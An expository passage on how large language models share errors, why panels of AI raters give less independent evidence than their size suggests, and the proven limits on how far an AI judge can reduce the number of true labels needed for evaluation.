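AI models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

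Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 pairs of chatbot answers, where the task was to choose the better one. They measured the correlation *ρ* between raters' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A panel of *k* raters then gives roughly as much independent evidence as this many independent raters:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

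| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three models in the last row come from different companies, yet they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent raters would. A panel of the five small models and six leading ones gave as much evidence as 3.8 independent raters, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models in the last row.

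Wrong benchmark labels may explain part of the high correlation, because accurate raters all disagree with them. If 4% of the labels were wrong, raters who matched 92% of labels would show a correlation of about 0.43 even if their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors made little difference, but they tested this on a panel of the small models, which make so many errors that a few wrong labels hardly matter.

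Shared errors limit what a vote can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In Kohli's experiment, nine models gave about as much evidence as two independent ones, and their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method did no better than a simple majority in that experiment, with 70.7% of items right compared with 72.0%.

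When one model is asked the same question many times, its answers aren't independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that treating them as independent makes the error rate look too low.

### How far a few true labels go

AI ratings that supplement true labels, rather than replace them, do little to reduce the number of labels needed when the model under evaluation is at least as good as the model judging it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove this in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* for a developer who wants to know how often a new model answers correctly, and who has a few true labels and unlimited ratings from an AI judge.

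The developer can't rely on the judge's ratings alone, because a judge that is wrong about a question can mark a correct answer as wrong. If several new models answer yes/no questions correctly wherever the judge would, and differ only in how many of the judge's errors they avoid, the judge will rank the most accurate model last. Kim and colleagues saw a milder version of this in real data, where judges underrated models more accurate than themselves.

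True labels can correct the bias. The developer takes the judge's average rating over a large number of answers, uses the truly labeled answers to measure how far the judge is off on average, and subtracts the difference. A refined version combines this estimate with the plain average of the true labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method improves on the refined version without further information about the individual questions. At best, it makes each true label worth this many labels:

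1 / (1 − *r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth. If the judge's ratings are right at least half the time, but no more often than the new model's answers, *r*² cannot exceed one half. So the judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed, however many ratings it produces.

The developer has to measure the judge's mistakes, which are at least as common as the new model's. Suppose the new model's answers and the judge's ratings are both right 95% of the time. The simple correction for the judge's bias then needs about as many true labels as measuring the new model's accuracy directly.

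A useful judge can still save some labels. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge flags every wrong answer and an equal number of correct ones. The developer then only has to learn what share of the flagged answers are wrong, and 1,000 true labels give about as much precision as 1,900 would without the judge. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 95% of the time but would save no labels, so high agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee any saving.

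In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, AI judges cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when they rated models considerably weaker than themselves. The limit also doesn't apply where judging an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a proof that a computer can check.

The result also applies to human judges. When an AI rater is the model under evaluation, a physician who is right less often than the rater is the weaker judge. Her verdicts cannot be treated as true labels, and at best they halve the number of true labels the website needs. If the website has 200 labels from trial results, adding her verdicts could make them as useful as up to 400 for claims of the same kind. If it has none, it cannot measure her bias or the rater's. It could reuse a correction from older or easier claims, but only by assuming that the bias is the same on the new claims, which it has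 no labels to check.
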